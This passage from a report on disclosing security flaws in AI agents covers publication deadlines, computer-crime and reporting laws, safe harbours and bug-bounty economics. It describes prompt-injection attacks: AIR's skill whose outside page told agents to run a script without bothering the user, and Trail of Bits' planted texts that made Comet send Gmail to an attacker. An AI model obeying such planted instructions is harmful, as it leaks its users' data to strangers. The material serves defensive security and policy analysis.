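Whether finders can choose their own publication date may depend on how they submitted the report. Bounty programmes commonly ask for confidentiality in return for payment and legal protection, and a client who commissions a test usually controls the results by contract. Wardle had no such agreement with Meta over this flaw when he published.

In its 2023 disclosure policy, OpenAI told finders to keep details confidential until its security team authorised their release. OpenAI aimed to give that authorisation within 90 days of receiving the report, but a finder who had heard nothing by day 91 was still supposed to wait. The usual kind of deadline, such as Project Zero's, lets the finder publish on day 90 even if the developer objects.

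Firms have nevertheless published a good deal about OpenAI's products. Radware announced ZombieAgent 104 days after reporting it, once OpenAI had fixed it, and Tenable described the Bing route before OpenAI had deployed a fix. Neither case shows whether OpenAI would enforce the rule against a firm that published without permission, and a small firm that depends on bounty payments may be unwilling to take that risk.

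It is reasonable to keep a flaw confidential until the developer repairs it, and a finder who accepts money can fairly owe the developer some patience. But a developer that rejects a report by saying the behaviour is expected and not a vulnerability has little ground for keeping that behaviour secret. A fair rule would release the finder from confidentiality when the developer closes the report without a repair, or when a fixed period ends. Meta evidently sees the problem from the finder's side, because it generally refuses non-disclosure agreements over the flaws it finds in other companies' code.

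The law can restrict publication even without a contract. Rein Security waited 35 days past its own deadline and still withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons. The law can also require developers to report some flaws to the authorities by a set date.

### Sooner, later or the same

The best argument for publishing sooner is that agents are unusually easy to repair or stop using. A developer that hosts its agent can change it for everyone in an afternoon, as OpenAI nearly did with AgentForger, and a user can disconnect it in a minute. The 90-day deadline was a compromise for products that needed a tested patch on millions of machines. If rediscovery is also becoming more common, each extra week of silence is riskier than it was ten years ago. A long deadline may also slow repairs, because busy teams often work on whatever is due first.

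Those who favour longer secrecy can answer that most of the quick repairs fixed ordinary software errors. When the weakness is in how a model treats text, developers need time to try several defences, and the first often fails. Published techniques also spread to other products. Radware's method of leaking data through a choice of links appeared in much the same form against Claude half a year later. Maintainers who now receive twice as many reports may be unable to keep to a schedule designed for fewer. OpenAI's June 2025 policy on flaws it finds in other people's software left the timing of publication open-ended by default.

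Measurements support keeping the present deadline, as they show no clear change in the pace of repairs or attacks. A deadline that everyone knows in advance also lets the developer plan and spares the finder from negotiating from a weak position. Open-ended secrecy removes the main pressure on a developer that would rather not act. This is a serious problem for agents, because a developer can always say that prompt injection has no complete fix.

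The evidence favours keeping 90 days as an outer limit but publishing much earlier when circumstances allow. For a hosted agent, a finder who has confirmed the repair can publish within days. For a program that users install, the finder should advise them to update as soon as the fix is out, but withhold the attack details for some weeks. If the deadline passes without a repair, the finder can still name the product, describe the danger and tell users which permission to remove, while keeping the planted text private. This helps attackers somewhat, but much less than publishing working code would.

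Early announcements like Project Zero's could also improve disclosure for products like Muse. Users would have learned more from a notice that an outside researcher had reported a serious flaw, with the date of the report and the deadline, than they did from the leaked story. The risk is that a notice shows attackers where to look, and AI makes looking easier. That risk is smallest for a product as large as Muse, which attackers are surely examining already, and greatest for a small open-source agent whose code anyone can search in a day.

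## What the law allows testers and requires of developers

Testers can freely choose when to publish their findings only if the testing was legal. In most countries, that depends on whether they had permission to use the computers involved, and an agent may use several companies' computers during a single task.

### Permission under US law

The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer by intentionally accessing it without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It is also an offence to knowingly send a program or command and intentionally cause damage. Companies can sue under the Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating the intrusion.

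In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "exceeding authorised access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A police officer had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Court held that this did not break the Act, because he had not entered a part of the computer that was closed to him, and a bad reason for using an open part is not enough. It did not decide whether terms of service can close off part of a computer, or whether that takes a technical barrier such as a password.

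This makes the two-account method fairly safe. The tester is a legitimate customer of the agent, and the planted email extracts only bills that the tester invented. The risk grows when an attack reaches beyond the tester's own data. Rein Security said it had run code on the system behind a retailer's shopping assistant, and it had not arranged this with the retailer. Courts have barely considered whether sending an email that an agent obeys counts as "access".

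In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. To qualify, testers must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must work in a way designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make that class of product or its users safer. Someone who looks for flaws to extort the owner does not qualify. Earning money from research doesn't disqualify a firm, but a test designed mainly as marketing might not meet the "solely" and "primarily" requirements.

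The policy binds only federal prosecutors. It gives defendants no right they can enforce in court, and the department can withdraw it. States have their own computer-crime laws, and a developer or its cloud provider can still sue.

Copyright law can also apply, even to a tester who works only on their own computer. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Decrypting an agent's app to see how it works could therefore be illegal. Every three years the Librarian of Congress grants exemptions, one of which covers good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, or on a system with its owner's permission.

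In October 2024 the Librarian renewed that exemption but refused to add one for research into bias and other harmful output from generative AI. The Copyright Office had concluded that section 1201 did not cause the researchers' main difficulties, such as losing their accounts, so an exemption would not solve them. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

### Britain and the European Union

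Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with the intention of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. An email that makes someone else's AI assistant open a file could fit that description, even if the sender never logs in to anything. Prosecutors do not have to prove damage or a bad motive. Parliament passed the Act without a defence for security research, but in December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities within set limits.

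A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires EU countries to criminalise intentional access "without right" where the offender gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. National laws can go further, and a few now explicitly protect researchers. Since 2023 Belgium has protected people who promptly report a flaw to the organisation concerned and the national cybersecurity centre, do no more than is needed to prove the flaw exists, and publish only with the centre's agreement. Portugal added its own exemption in December 2025.

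One test can fall under several of these laws, because the tester, the agent's servers and the person whose mail the agent reads may be in different countries. For example, Belgium's legal protection for testers is little help to a firm if the developer sues in California.

### What a safe harbour can promise

A safe harbour clause is a developer's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow its rules. A well-written clause also states that the developer authorises the testing. This protects testers more than the promise not to sue, because most of the offences described above require access without authorisation. The developer may also waive terms of service that would forbid the testing, and offer to confirm that the tester followed the rules if someone else sues.

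These promises normally apply only if testers use their own accounts, stop if they come across someone else's data, and keep the finding confidential. A firm that publishes before the developer allows it may therefore lose both its protection and its bounty. Piao and colleagues note that policies usually set out the safe harbour separately from their other legal terms, so a tester needs to read both. The 36% of AI companies in their sample with no reporting channel offered testers no such terms.

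A developer can authorise tests only on its own computers. When Zenity hijacked the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, Perplexity could have authorised the tests on the browser but not the agent's visit to 1Password's website. Similarly, a company that hires a firm to test its employees' Copilot can consent to the use of its own mail, but not to tests on the Microsoft servers that run the assistant. Before testing an agent, a security firm should list every service the agent will contact and check who runs each one. If a provider hasn't given permission, the firm can often run its own copy of the service and test against that instead.

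*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes broader protection for AI testing. Developers would promise not to sue good-faith researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical one). The second promise matters because automated systems may ban a tester for sending the hostile text that the test requires. In January 2026 HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research that companies can adopt for systems they own or control.

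Neither proposal has the force of law. Companies that adopt such terms are probably already the least likely to sue. The terms still help, because a university or insurer may refuse to support testing without written permission.

### AIR's add-on and the 26,000 agents

None of these promises would have covered the experiment that the security firm AIR made public in June 2026, because the computers it reached did not belong to any one developer. AIR's add-on, the web-design skill, passed its checks before AIR changed the outside page that the skill relied on. Hoppe reports that AIR said the experiment took less than an hour to prepare.

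According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR submitted the skill to a GitHub collection that had 156 skills and about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. The skill claimed to work with Stitch, a Google design tool, and the outside page's address resembled that product's name. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. The replacement page told agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR. The firm says it reached roughly 26,000 agents this way, some on corporate accounts, but nobody outside AIR has confirmed the number.

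The people who installed the skill had agreed to use a design tool, not to run AIR's script. Hoppe argues that by installing the skill, they gave their agents permission to run whatever followed. The software did allow that, but the users hadn't agreed to it. The skill also instructed the agent to handle the installation without bothering the user, so most users probably had no second chance to refuse.

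On a work computer, the employer's consent matters too. Under the British Act, consent must come from someone entitled to control access, and a designer who adds a skill to a company laptop may not be entitled to let in a stranger's code. The maintainers of the GitHub collection agreed to distribute the files they had reviewed, but the page AIR later changed was not among them. Google's consent is a separate matter, because AIR used the name of its product but did not enter its computers.

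AIR's defence, according to The Hacker News, is that the script was harmless by design and collected only the email address. The purpose was to show that none of the signals people use to judge a skill, including security scanners, GitHub stars and an open-source reputation, had caught this one. AIR could also argue that a criminal could have used the same access to steal files.

This is a reasonable defence against the charge of causing harm, and the Justice Department's policy gives weight to avoiding harm, but AIR still lacked consent. The experiment also wasn't needed to prove that scanners fail. The security firm Trail of Bits had got past several scanners three weeks earlier, including some of those AIR tested, so AIR's main addition was the number of people it reached.

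AIR could have counted the installations without collecting email addresses. A random number from each installation would have been enough for the total, and the part of each address after the @ sign would have identified most companies. Email addresses are usually personal data under EU law, so AIR needed a legal basis for collecting them from anyone in the EU. The best reason to keep full addresses would have been to tell people afterwards what had happened, but The Hacker News does not mention that AIR did so. AIR could instead have recruited companies that agreed to take part without telling their employees when the test would happen, which is how many firms run tests with fake phishing emails.

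Sequoia Capital, one of AIR's investors, writes in its announcement *Partnering with Air* that in a later, larger experiment AIR found 925 skills that loaded material from dead links. AIR registered the abandoned addresses and, in Sequoia's words, "took control of the roughly 134,000 agents that had installed them". Registering an abandoned address and counting the requests that arrive there are normally legal. Sending commands back would raise the same question of consent as the June experiment, and Sequoia does not make clear whether AIR did so.

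AIR released its own scanner for skills on the day it published this research. Sequoia Capital said it most liked the team's pattern of finding a hole, proving it, publishing it and then releasing a tool that closes it. AIR also has products that vet and monitor add-ons for companies, so a large count of hijacked agents is good publicity for the firm. That is a good reason for someone outside the firm to review such an experiment before it begins.

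### When developers must report

Several laws require companies to tell an authority or their customers about security problems, but each has its own trigger. The main ones for agents are:

| Law | Who must report | What triggers the duty | To whom | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | The product's manufacturer | A vulnerability that a malicious actor has exploited, or a severe security incident | The EU cybersecurity agency ENISA and a national response team | 24 hours |
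| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider of a high-risk AI system | A serious incident | The authority in the country where it happened | 15 days, or less in the worst cases |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organisation that decides how the data is used | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | The data protection authority | 72 hours |
| California data-breach law | The business that holds the data | Someone unauthorised acquires listed kinds of personal data | The people affected | 30 days |
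| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | A safety incident | A state office | 72 hours |

#### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU, including cloud processing that a product needs to function. The Act would normally cover an agent with a desktop or phone app. One that runs entirely in a web browser may instead fall under EU rules for cloud providers.

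The Act entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026, including to products already on the market, and most of its other provisions apply from 11 December 2027. After the 24-hour warning, the manufacturer must send a fuller notification within 72 hours of learning of the attack, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy. It must also inform affected users.

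Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, points out that a newly discovered bug generally becomes reportable only when there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited it. Mayoral-Vilches expects this trigger to fail as attackers automate their work. If AI systems probe every product continuously, there will be evidence of attacks on all of them, but if these systems leave fainter traces than human attackers do, there will be no evidence to trigger a report.

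For agents, missing evidence seems the greater danger, because a planted email looks like ordinary mail and a hijacked assistant acts under its user's name. A developer can still find such an attack if it keeps good logs, but with poor ones it may never learn anything it has to report. Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops AI security agents, and the paper's remedy is continuous checking by such agents. That is a reason to be cautious about the remedy, but anyone can check the paper's account of the trigger against the text of the Act.

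Requiring manufacturers to report every serious vulnerability would have given the authorities a large collection of unrepaired flaws, which attackers would want to steal. Even the narrower duty creates some of this risk, because manufacturers often can't repair a flaw within 24 hours. The Act therefore lets the national team that receives a report delay sharing it with other countries if there are good security reasons.

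Mayoral-Vilches deliberately leaves aside whether prompt injection falls under the Act. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in a product that a cyber threat can exploit, and makes no exception for weaknesses in a model. A flaw that leads an assistant to send its user's mail to a stranger would seem to qualify, whatever its cause. A developer could still argue that a model's general tendency to follow planted text is a known limitation and not a particular vulnerability, much as some now do when they reject reports.

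#### The AI Act

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents only for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who receives public benefits. An incident is serious if it leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Providers have ten days to report a death and two days to report the disruption of critical infrastructure.

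The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment, so developers of such systems need to check which date is in force. An ordinary email assistant is not a high-risk system, so the postponement makes little difference to it. Under a separate rule, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay since August 2025.

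#### Data-breach law

The GDPR has been in force since 2018 and applies whether or not AI was involved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed extending the 72-hour reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring a report to the authority only when a breach is likely to put people at high risk. Until such a change becomes law, the 72-hour deadline applies. In the United States, every state has its own breach law. California's 30-day limit took effect in January 2026. Before that, the state required notice without unreasonable delay but set no number of days.

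#### State laws on frontier AI

California's SB 53, which also took effect in January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it focuses on catastrophes. Its definition of a critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model, but only if this causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Even the intrusion at Hugging Face would qualify only under the deception criterion, if at all, because nobody was hurt.

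New York's RAISE Act has a similar aim and a shorter deadline. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A private report, then an attack

Suppose a firm shows a developer that its email assistant can be made to forward a user's mail to a stranger. The assistant has a phone app, and its customers include companies and individuals in Europe and California. The firm tested with two accounts of its own and made-up emails, and the developer knows of no attack.

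None of the deadlines in the table starts. No malicious actor has exploited the flaw, and the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act states that vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The developer may report the flaw voluntarily. No personal data has been breached either, since the only mail that moved was fake. If the testers had opened a real customer's message, even by accident, a deadline could start, because that would be unauthorised access to personal data.

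The developer has other duties. The GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, and a developer would struggle to defend ignoring a leak it could reproduce. The developer should also search its logs, because the absence of a known attack means little until someone has looked for one. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and to publish information about them once an update is available, although they may delay publication until users have had a chance to install it. A silent fix like the one to Claude Code's network sandbox would then be much harder to justify in the EU.

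Now suppose that at nine o'clock on a Monday morning, the developer finds evidence in its logs that a stranger used the flaw to take customers' mail. Several duties begin:

- By nine on Tuesday, the developer must send the first warning under the Cyber Resilience Act, and by nine on Thursday the fuller notification. It must also tell affected users about the problem and anything they can do to protect themselves.
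- For individual customers, the developer probably decides how their data is used, so it also has until Thursday morning to notify the data protection authority. If the theft is likely to put people at high risk, it must tell them directly without undue delay.
- For mail belonging to a business customer, the developer must alert that business without undue delay. The business normally has to notify the authority itself, within 72 hours of learning about the breach.
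- In California, the 30-day limit applies if the stolen mail contained listed kinds of data, such as a name with a social security number, or a login with its password. Ordinary private correspondence may not count.

The AI Act's Article 73 would still not apply, because the assistant is not high-risk. If the same agent also screened job applications, the theft could qualify as a serious incident once the high-risk rules take effect, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably require nothing, because stolen mail is far less serious than the catastrophes they address.

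The outside firm has no reporting deadline under any of these laws. If the firm doubts that the developer has searched its logs properly, the Cyber Resilience Act allows it to report the flaw voluntarily to a national response team.

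## Comparison with penetration tests and bug bounties

Most of the attacks described so far came from firms that picked their own targets and paid for the work themselves. Software companies also invite outsiders to attack their products, paying for testers' time in a penetration test and only for results in a bug bounty. Both practices became common long before anyone deployed AI agents, and both need changes to work well for agents.

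### A penetration test from contract to retest

A penetration test begins with a contract in which the client and the testing firm list the systems the testers may attack, the dates, and anything off limits, such as knocking a service offline or deceiving employees. They also decide how much the testers will know. In a "black box" test, the testers start with only the information a stranger would have, while in a "white box" test, the client gives them source code and design documents. The contract gives the written permission that makes the attack legal, and it usually requires the testers to keep the results confidential.

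The testers then map the target, run scanning software, look for weaknesses by hand and try to exploit what they find. In a 2008 guide, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls the stages planning, discovery, attack and reporting, and expects testers to return to discovery whenever an attack gives them access to new systems. Testers note the time of each action so that the client can tell their traffic from a real intruder's. If they find a critical flaw or traces of a real attack, they phone the client at once instead of waiting for the report.

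A penetration test report describes each vulnerability, its severity, the steps that exploit it and a suggested repair. The client's engineers make the repairs. Some weeks later, the testers repeat the attacks that worked and mark each vulnerability as fixed, partly fixed or open. The security standard for companies that handle payment cards requires a penetration test at least once a year and after any significant change, followed by a repeat test to confirm the repairs. The client normally owns the report. The client's customers may get a short letter confirming that a test took place, but they rarely see the findings.

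AI developers often call such work "red teaming", a term that originally meant something broader. Majumdar and colleagues trace it to military war games and say the US National Security Agency brought the idea to computer security in the 1980s. A red team in the original sense questions a project's assumptions from the start, including whether to build the system at all. A penetration test more narrowly aims to find and prove technical weaknesses in an existing system.

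### What changes when the target is an agent

In conventional software, a retest usually needs one attempt per flaw, because an attack that fails against the corrected code will also fail the next day. With an agent, the attack may have failed by luck. If the attack still succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest success rate that *n* straight failures leave plausible, at 95% confidence, is therefore:

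p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

An attack that fails 10 times in a row could still work up to 26% of the time. That upper limit falls to 3% after 100 failures and 1% after about 300. Trying each attack once or twice, as testers would when retesting a web application, therefore gives almost no evidence about whether an attack that depends on a language model still works. Even 300 failures cover only one wording, so testers also need to write new versions of the attack.

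Test results can also go out of date quickly. The developer of a hosted agent can replace the model the week after the test, and some products let each user choose one. In the email-agent study, success rates differed widely between models. A new model is surely a "significant change" under the payment-card standard, but a deployer may not notice it. The contract should therefore record the model version, connected tools and permission settings, and provide for a shorter test when any of them changes. Findings about ordinary code last longer. Manifold's forged click, for example, worked whichever Claude model the user selected, so a good report would separate such flaws from those that depend on the model.

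A client's permission to test its agent doesn't cover tools that belong to other companies. OpenAI requires bounty hunters to respect third parties' terms of service when they test tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. A copy of an outside service is a safer target, but it may lack the detail that makes an attack possible. For example, Tenable's attack on ChatGPT relied on Bing's redirects, which a simple copy would probably have lacked.

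Majumdar and colleagues conclude that no amount of testing before deployment can anticipate every problem, and they recommend continuous monitoring and evaluation afterwards. They also warn that red teaming becomes "merely a performative exercise" if nobody tracks the findings, fixes the problems and checks the fixes. The same warning could apply to conventional penetration tests, although a single good retest there gives stronger evidence that a flaw is fixed.

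### A commissioned test of Comet before launch

Perplexity hired the consultancy Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before releasing it. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work, which included an audit in April 2025.

The testers began with a threat model, a description of what an attacker might want and how they could get it. They divided the product into two zones. The user's computer holds cookies and browsing data, while Perplexity's servers run the chat and the agent. Then they looked for tools that carry data between the zones. The assistant could fetch web pages, control the browser and search the browsing history, and an attacker might use planted text to reach private data through any of these tools.

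The team used this map to develop four prompt injection techniques and built five working attacks with them. In each attack, when the user asked the assistant to summarise a page that the attacker controlled, the assistant copied the user's Gmail messages to the attacker's server. The techniques relied on false pretexts, such as presenting the theft as a security check, and on imitating messages from the user or the software. Several techniques worked better in combination.

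Small changes in wording can determine whether such an attack works. In one case, testers accidentally misspelled words in a fake warning, and the attack worked. When they corrected the spelling, the assistant recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it. A tester who had written the correct version first might have recorded a successful defence.

Trail of Bits published a good account of its method, but not until February 2026, ten months after the audit. It printed the planted texts, included a video of one attack and gave five recommendations, among them keeping outside content separate from instructions and giving an agent only the permissions it needs. It left out the number of attempts, the success rates, the length and price of the test, and any retest result. For the repairs, readers have to rely on the word of Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, who said the work helped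 the company "identify and close these gaps before launch".

Other researchers hijacked Comet after its release. *Agentic Browser Security* describes a prompt injection that Chaikin and Kaul Sahib found while working for Brave, a rival browser company that was building its own agent. Zenity hijacked Comet with calendar invitations in the autumn. These attacks do not prove that the audit was poor. Perplexity may have closed all five routes without changing the model's underlying tendency, or it may have changed the product between the audit and the launch. Retest results would help show which explanation is right. When Anthropic commissioned attacks on Claude Opus 4.8, it published success rates with and without its extra safeguards, which outsiders can compare with the next model's results. Anthropic still decided what to publish, as clients normally do.

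### How a bug bounty works

A bounty programme is a standing offer to anyone who accepts its rules. The developer publishes a list of products, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the rules of testing. Apple, for example, pays only for the first complete and actionable report of a flaw, which must include a reliable way to reproduce it. The finder loses the reward if the flaw becomes public before Apple releases an update with an advisory. When only the first report is rewarded and three people each spend a week on the same flaw, two of them go unpaid and the developer gets three weeks of work for one reward.

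Piao and colleagues found that 40% of the 264 AI companies they studied ran a bug bounty programme. Ten of those programmes were private, open only to invited researchers. Another 16% of the companies had a formal disclosure policy but paid no money.

Research on bug bounties for conventional software is mostly favourable. Piao and colleagues cite studies in which bounties increased the number of reported vulnerabilities, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. A 2013 study by Matthew Finifter, Devdatta Akhawe and David Wagner examined the programmes for the browsers Chrome and Firefox. Over three years, Chrome's programme cost about $580,000 and paid 501 bounties, while Firefox's cost about $570,000 and paid 190. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities that Chrome patched and listed in its advisories, and 24% of Firefox's. The researchers judged both programmes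 efficient compared with hiring full-time specialists. Most people who received a bounty received only one.

Those results may not apply to agents. Browser flaws are mostly errors in code, and an engineer can usually confirm one by running a file. The comparison with salaries also depends on how much time the developer's staff spend on worthless reports, which has increased since 2013.

### What agent flaws earn

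Programmes differ in which flaws they accept, so their maximum rewards are only roughly comparable:

| Developer | Reward | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Up to $7,500 | High-severity abuse and safety flaws, including hijacked agents |
| Google | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses | Changing a victim's account or data through a leading AI product |
| Google | Up to $15,000 before bonuses | Stealing sensitive data through a leading or standard AI product |
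| Microsoft | Up to $30,000 | Flaws in Copilot |
| Anthropic | $100 in one known case | Guan's hijacking of the code-review tool, which Anthropic rated critical |

OpenAI's figure comes from SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. According to the article, OpenAI pays the top amount only for a consistently reproducible flaw reported with clear recommendations for fixing it. Google set its amounts in October 2025, after it had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in AI products, according to SecurityWeek. Google's higher figure includes bonuses for quality and novelty, according to *Google*, an article on the German technology site heise.

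Microsoft's maximum was still $30,000 in August 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft pays security researchers $20M following AI-backed surge in bug reports*. A programme that covers Copilot Studio, where customers build their own agents, also pays $1,250 to $30,000, and Microsoft says it may pay more for an exceptional report. In February 2025, Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI Bounty Program* (2025) also introduced rewards of up to $5,000 for moderate flaws in the consumer version. Microsoft typically pays nothing for a vulnerability pattern if it is already developing broad protections against it. This exclusion matters for agents because a firm could spend weeks finding a new route for prompt injection and then learn that Microsoft considers the pattern known.

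Anthropic merged its separate disclosure programme into its bounty in May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its best-documented large rewards are for jailbreaks. In 2025, it offered invited testers up to $25,000 for defeating a new safeguard before its release (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*). Anthropic chose the testers and gave them early access, as in a commissioned test, but paid only for success, as in a bounty. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

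These rewards are small compared with those for other products. Google pays up to $1.5 million for one kind of attack on its Pixel phones, 75 times its basic maximum for an AI product. Of the 33 AI companies whose reward rules Piao and colleagues could compare, 20 paid the same rates for AI flaws as for other flaws, nine paid more than for most conventional flaws of the same severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for its most serious conventional flaws.

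The reward for a flaw depends on both how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to get the same finding from somebody else. Breaking into a phone's security chip takes rare skills, whereas many people can plant instructions for an agent in an email. A low reward therefore doesn't mean that the developer thinks the flaw is harmless. Stolen mail harms the user just as much when the attack was easy, so a bounty's prices are a poor guide to which flaws are most dangerous.

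### Microsoft's record year

AI has made it easier to find vulnerabilities and to write reports about them, and in 2026 bounty programmes began to change their rules because of it. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) gives Microsoft's totals for the twelve months to June 2026. Microsoft (2025) published most of the figures for the year before, and Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* gives the number of reports for that earlier year. The means in the table are calculated from the rounded totals.

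| | Year to June 2025 | Year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total paid | About $17 million | More than $20 million |
| Researchers paid | 344 | 562 |
| Eligible reports | 1,469 | 2,531 |
| Mean per researcher | About $49,400 | About $35,600 |
| Mean per eligible report | About $11,600 | About $7,900 |

The number of researchers had been flat until then, at 343 the year before the table begins, but it rose by 63% in one year. Researchers each submitted about as many eligible reports as before, an average of 4.5 compared with 4.3, so their mean income fell because the average report earned less.

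Part of the explanation is that Microsoft began during the year to pay for some flaws outside its traditional programmes, including flaws in other companies' code that affect its services. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software* quotes Tom Gallagher, who runs Microsoft's response centre, on the need to protect against attackers who reach a larger target through its suppliers. The wider scope should help with agents, because their third-party tools are often covered by neither the agent maker's programme nor the tool maker's. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the new policy led to more than 300 reports and more than $800,000 in awards, or roughly $2,700 per report.

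Without those reports, the mean would still have dropped to about $8,600, so the wider scope accounts for only about a fifth of the fall. Microsoft pointed to the growing use of AI in security research, and eSecurity Planet says AI drove a steep rise in reports in the second half of the year. This is consistent with more people finding more routine flaws, although the totals can't prove it. The totals also include only reports that Microsoft accepted as eligible, so they don't show how much useless material its staff had to read.

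### Apple's cap and the report from Bynario

Apple responded by capping the number of reports a researcher can have open at once. 9to5Mac reports that Apple confirmed the cap and a 30-day cooling-off period for anyone who reaches it. Researchers can ask for an exception.

The security firm Bynario used AI to find a serious flaw in macOS that let a remote attacker create files and then run commands with full administrator rights. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Bynario could not submit the flaw promptly because it had filed 50 bugs in three weeks and reached a cap on submissions, which was meant to limit AI-generated reports.

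Apple later contacted the firm and repaired the flaw. eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings* notes that the advisory for CVE-2026-43760 credits Bynario's founder, Alfredo Pesoli, and two other researchers. The delay did no known harm, but the firm needed publicity or a private contact to get round a rule that should have had a working exception. Nobody has published how many of the first 50 reports were valid. If most were, the cap penalised a productive finder for Apple's backlog, because a valid report stays open until Apple deals with it.

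eSecurity Planet suggests a faster route for finders who can show a reproducible attack and a good record, and points out that GitHub already uses researchers' records to decide what access they get at first. In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme, as Hale (2026), in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*, describes. Such rules save time, but they work against newcomers. A start-up with one excellent finding about an agent has no record to show, so the exception should depend mainly on the evidence in the report.

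### Google's new prices

SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that Google raised its maximum reward for an attack on the security chip in Pixel phones from $1 million to $1.5 million, provided the attack needs no click and survives a restart. For Chrome, the basic reward for a memory error, a common kind of browser flaw, is now $500, and finders earn more if they show that an attacker could reach and exploit it. Some rewards are a tenth of what they were, but Google still expected to pay more in total than the $17.1 million it paid in 2025.

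*Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* (Paganini, 2026) described Google's changes on 3 May, about three months before Microsoft's record and Apple's cap, although The Next Web places all three in the same week. Google therefore acted before the summer's figures were known, which makes it less likely that the three companies were reacting to one sudden event.

Google also asked Chrome researchers for shorter reports. It reasoned that AI now produces long write-ups without effort and Google's own tools can explain a bug, so the useful part is a file that triggers it. By contrast, Microsoft (2026) requires a detailed technical analysis, the affected version and, as far as possible, the root cause, as well as a reliable and minimal demonstration. Since 20 October 2026, Microsoft has judged every bounty report as either Complete or Not Complete based on the first submission. An incomplete report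 may earn less, even if the finder adds the missing evidence later.

Both demands are harder to meet for an agent. An outside firm often can't tell which version of a hosted agent it tested or why the model followed planted text, and an attack that works in a third of sessions may not count as reliable. Microsoft's wording is somewhat flexible about the root cause. Developers could help by also stating how they judge the reliability of attacks on language models, as OpenAI did with its 50% rule.

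### False reports and true ones

The price changes dealt with real but routine findings, whereas false reports led Google to close part of a programme. On 1 October 2026 it stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. Google blamed automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026). It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and sent researchers to its other programmes in the meantime. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards flaws in widely shared software, had already paused new reports in the spring.

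As the share of valid reports falls, engineers spend more time checking reports for each real vulnerability they find. If each report takes an hour to check, finding a real vulnerability takes two hours on average when half of the reports are valid, and 20 hours when one in 20 is. An engineer may be able to reject a false report of a conventional bug after running the attached file once. A false report about an agent takes longer to dismiss, because a genuine attack can also fail on the first try. A programme for agents could therefore become unworkable at a volume of false reports that a browser programme could handle.

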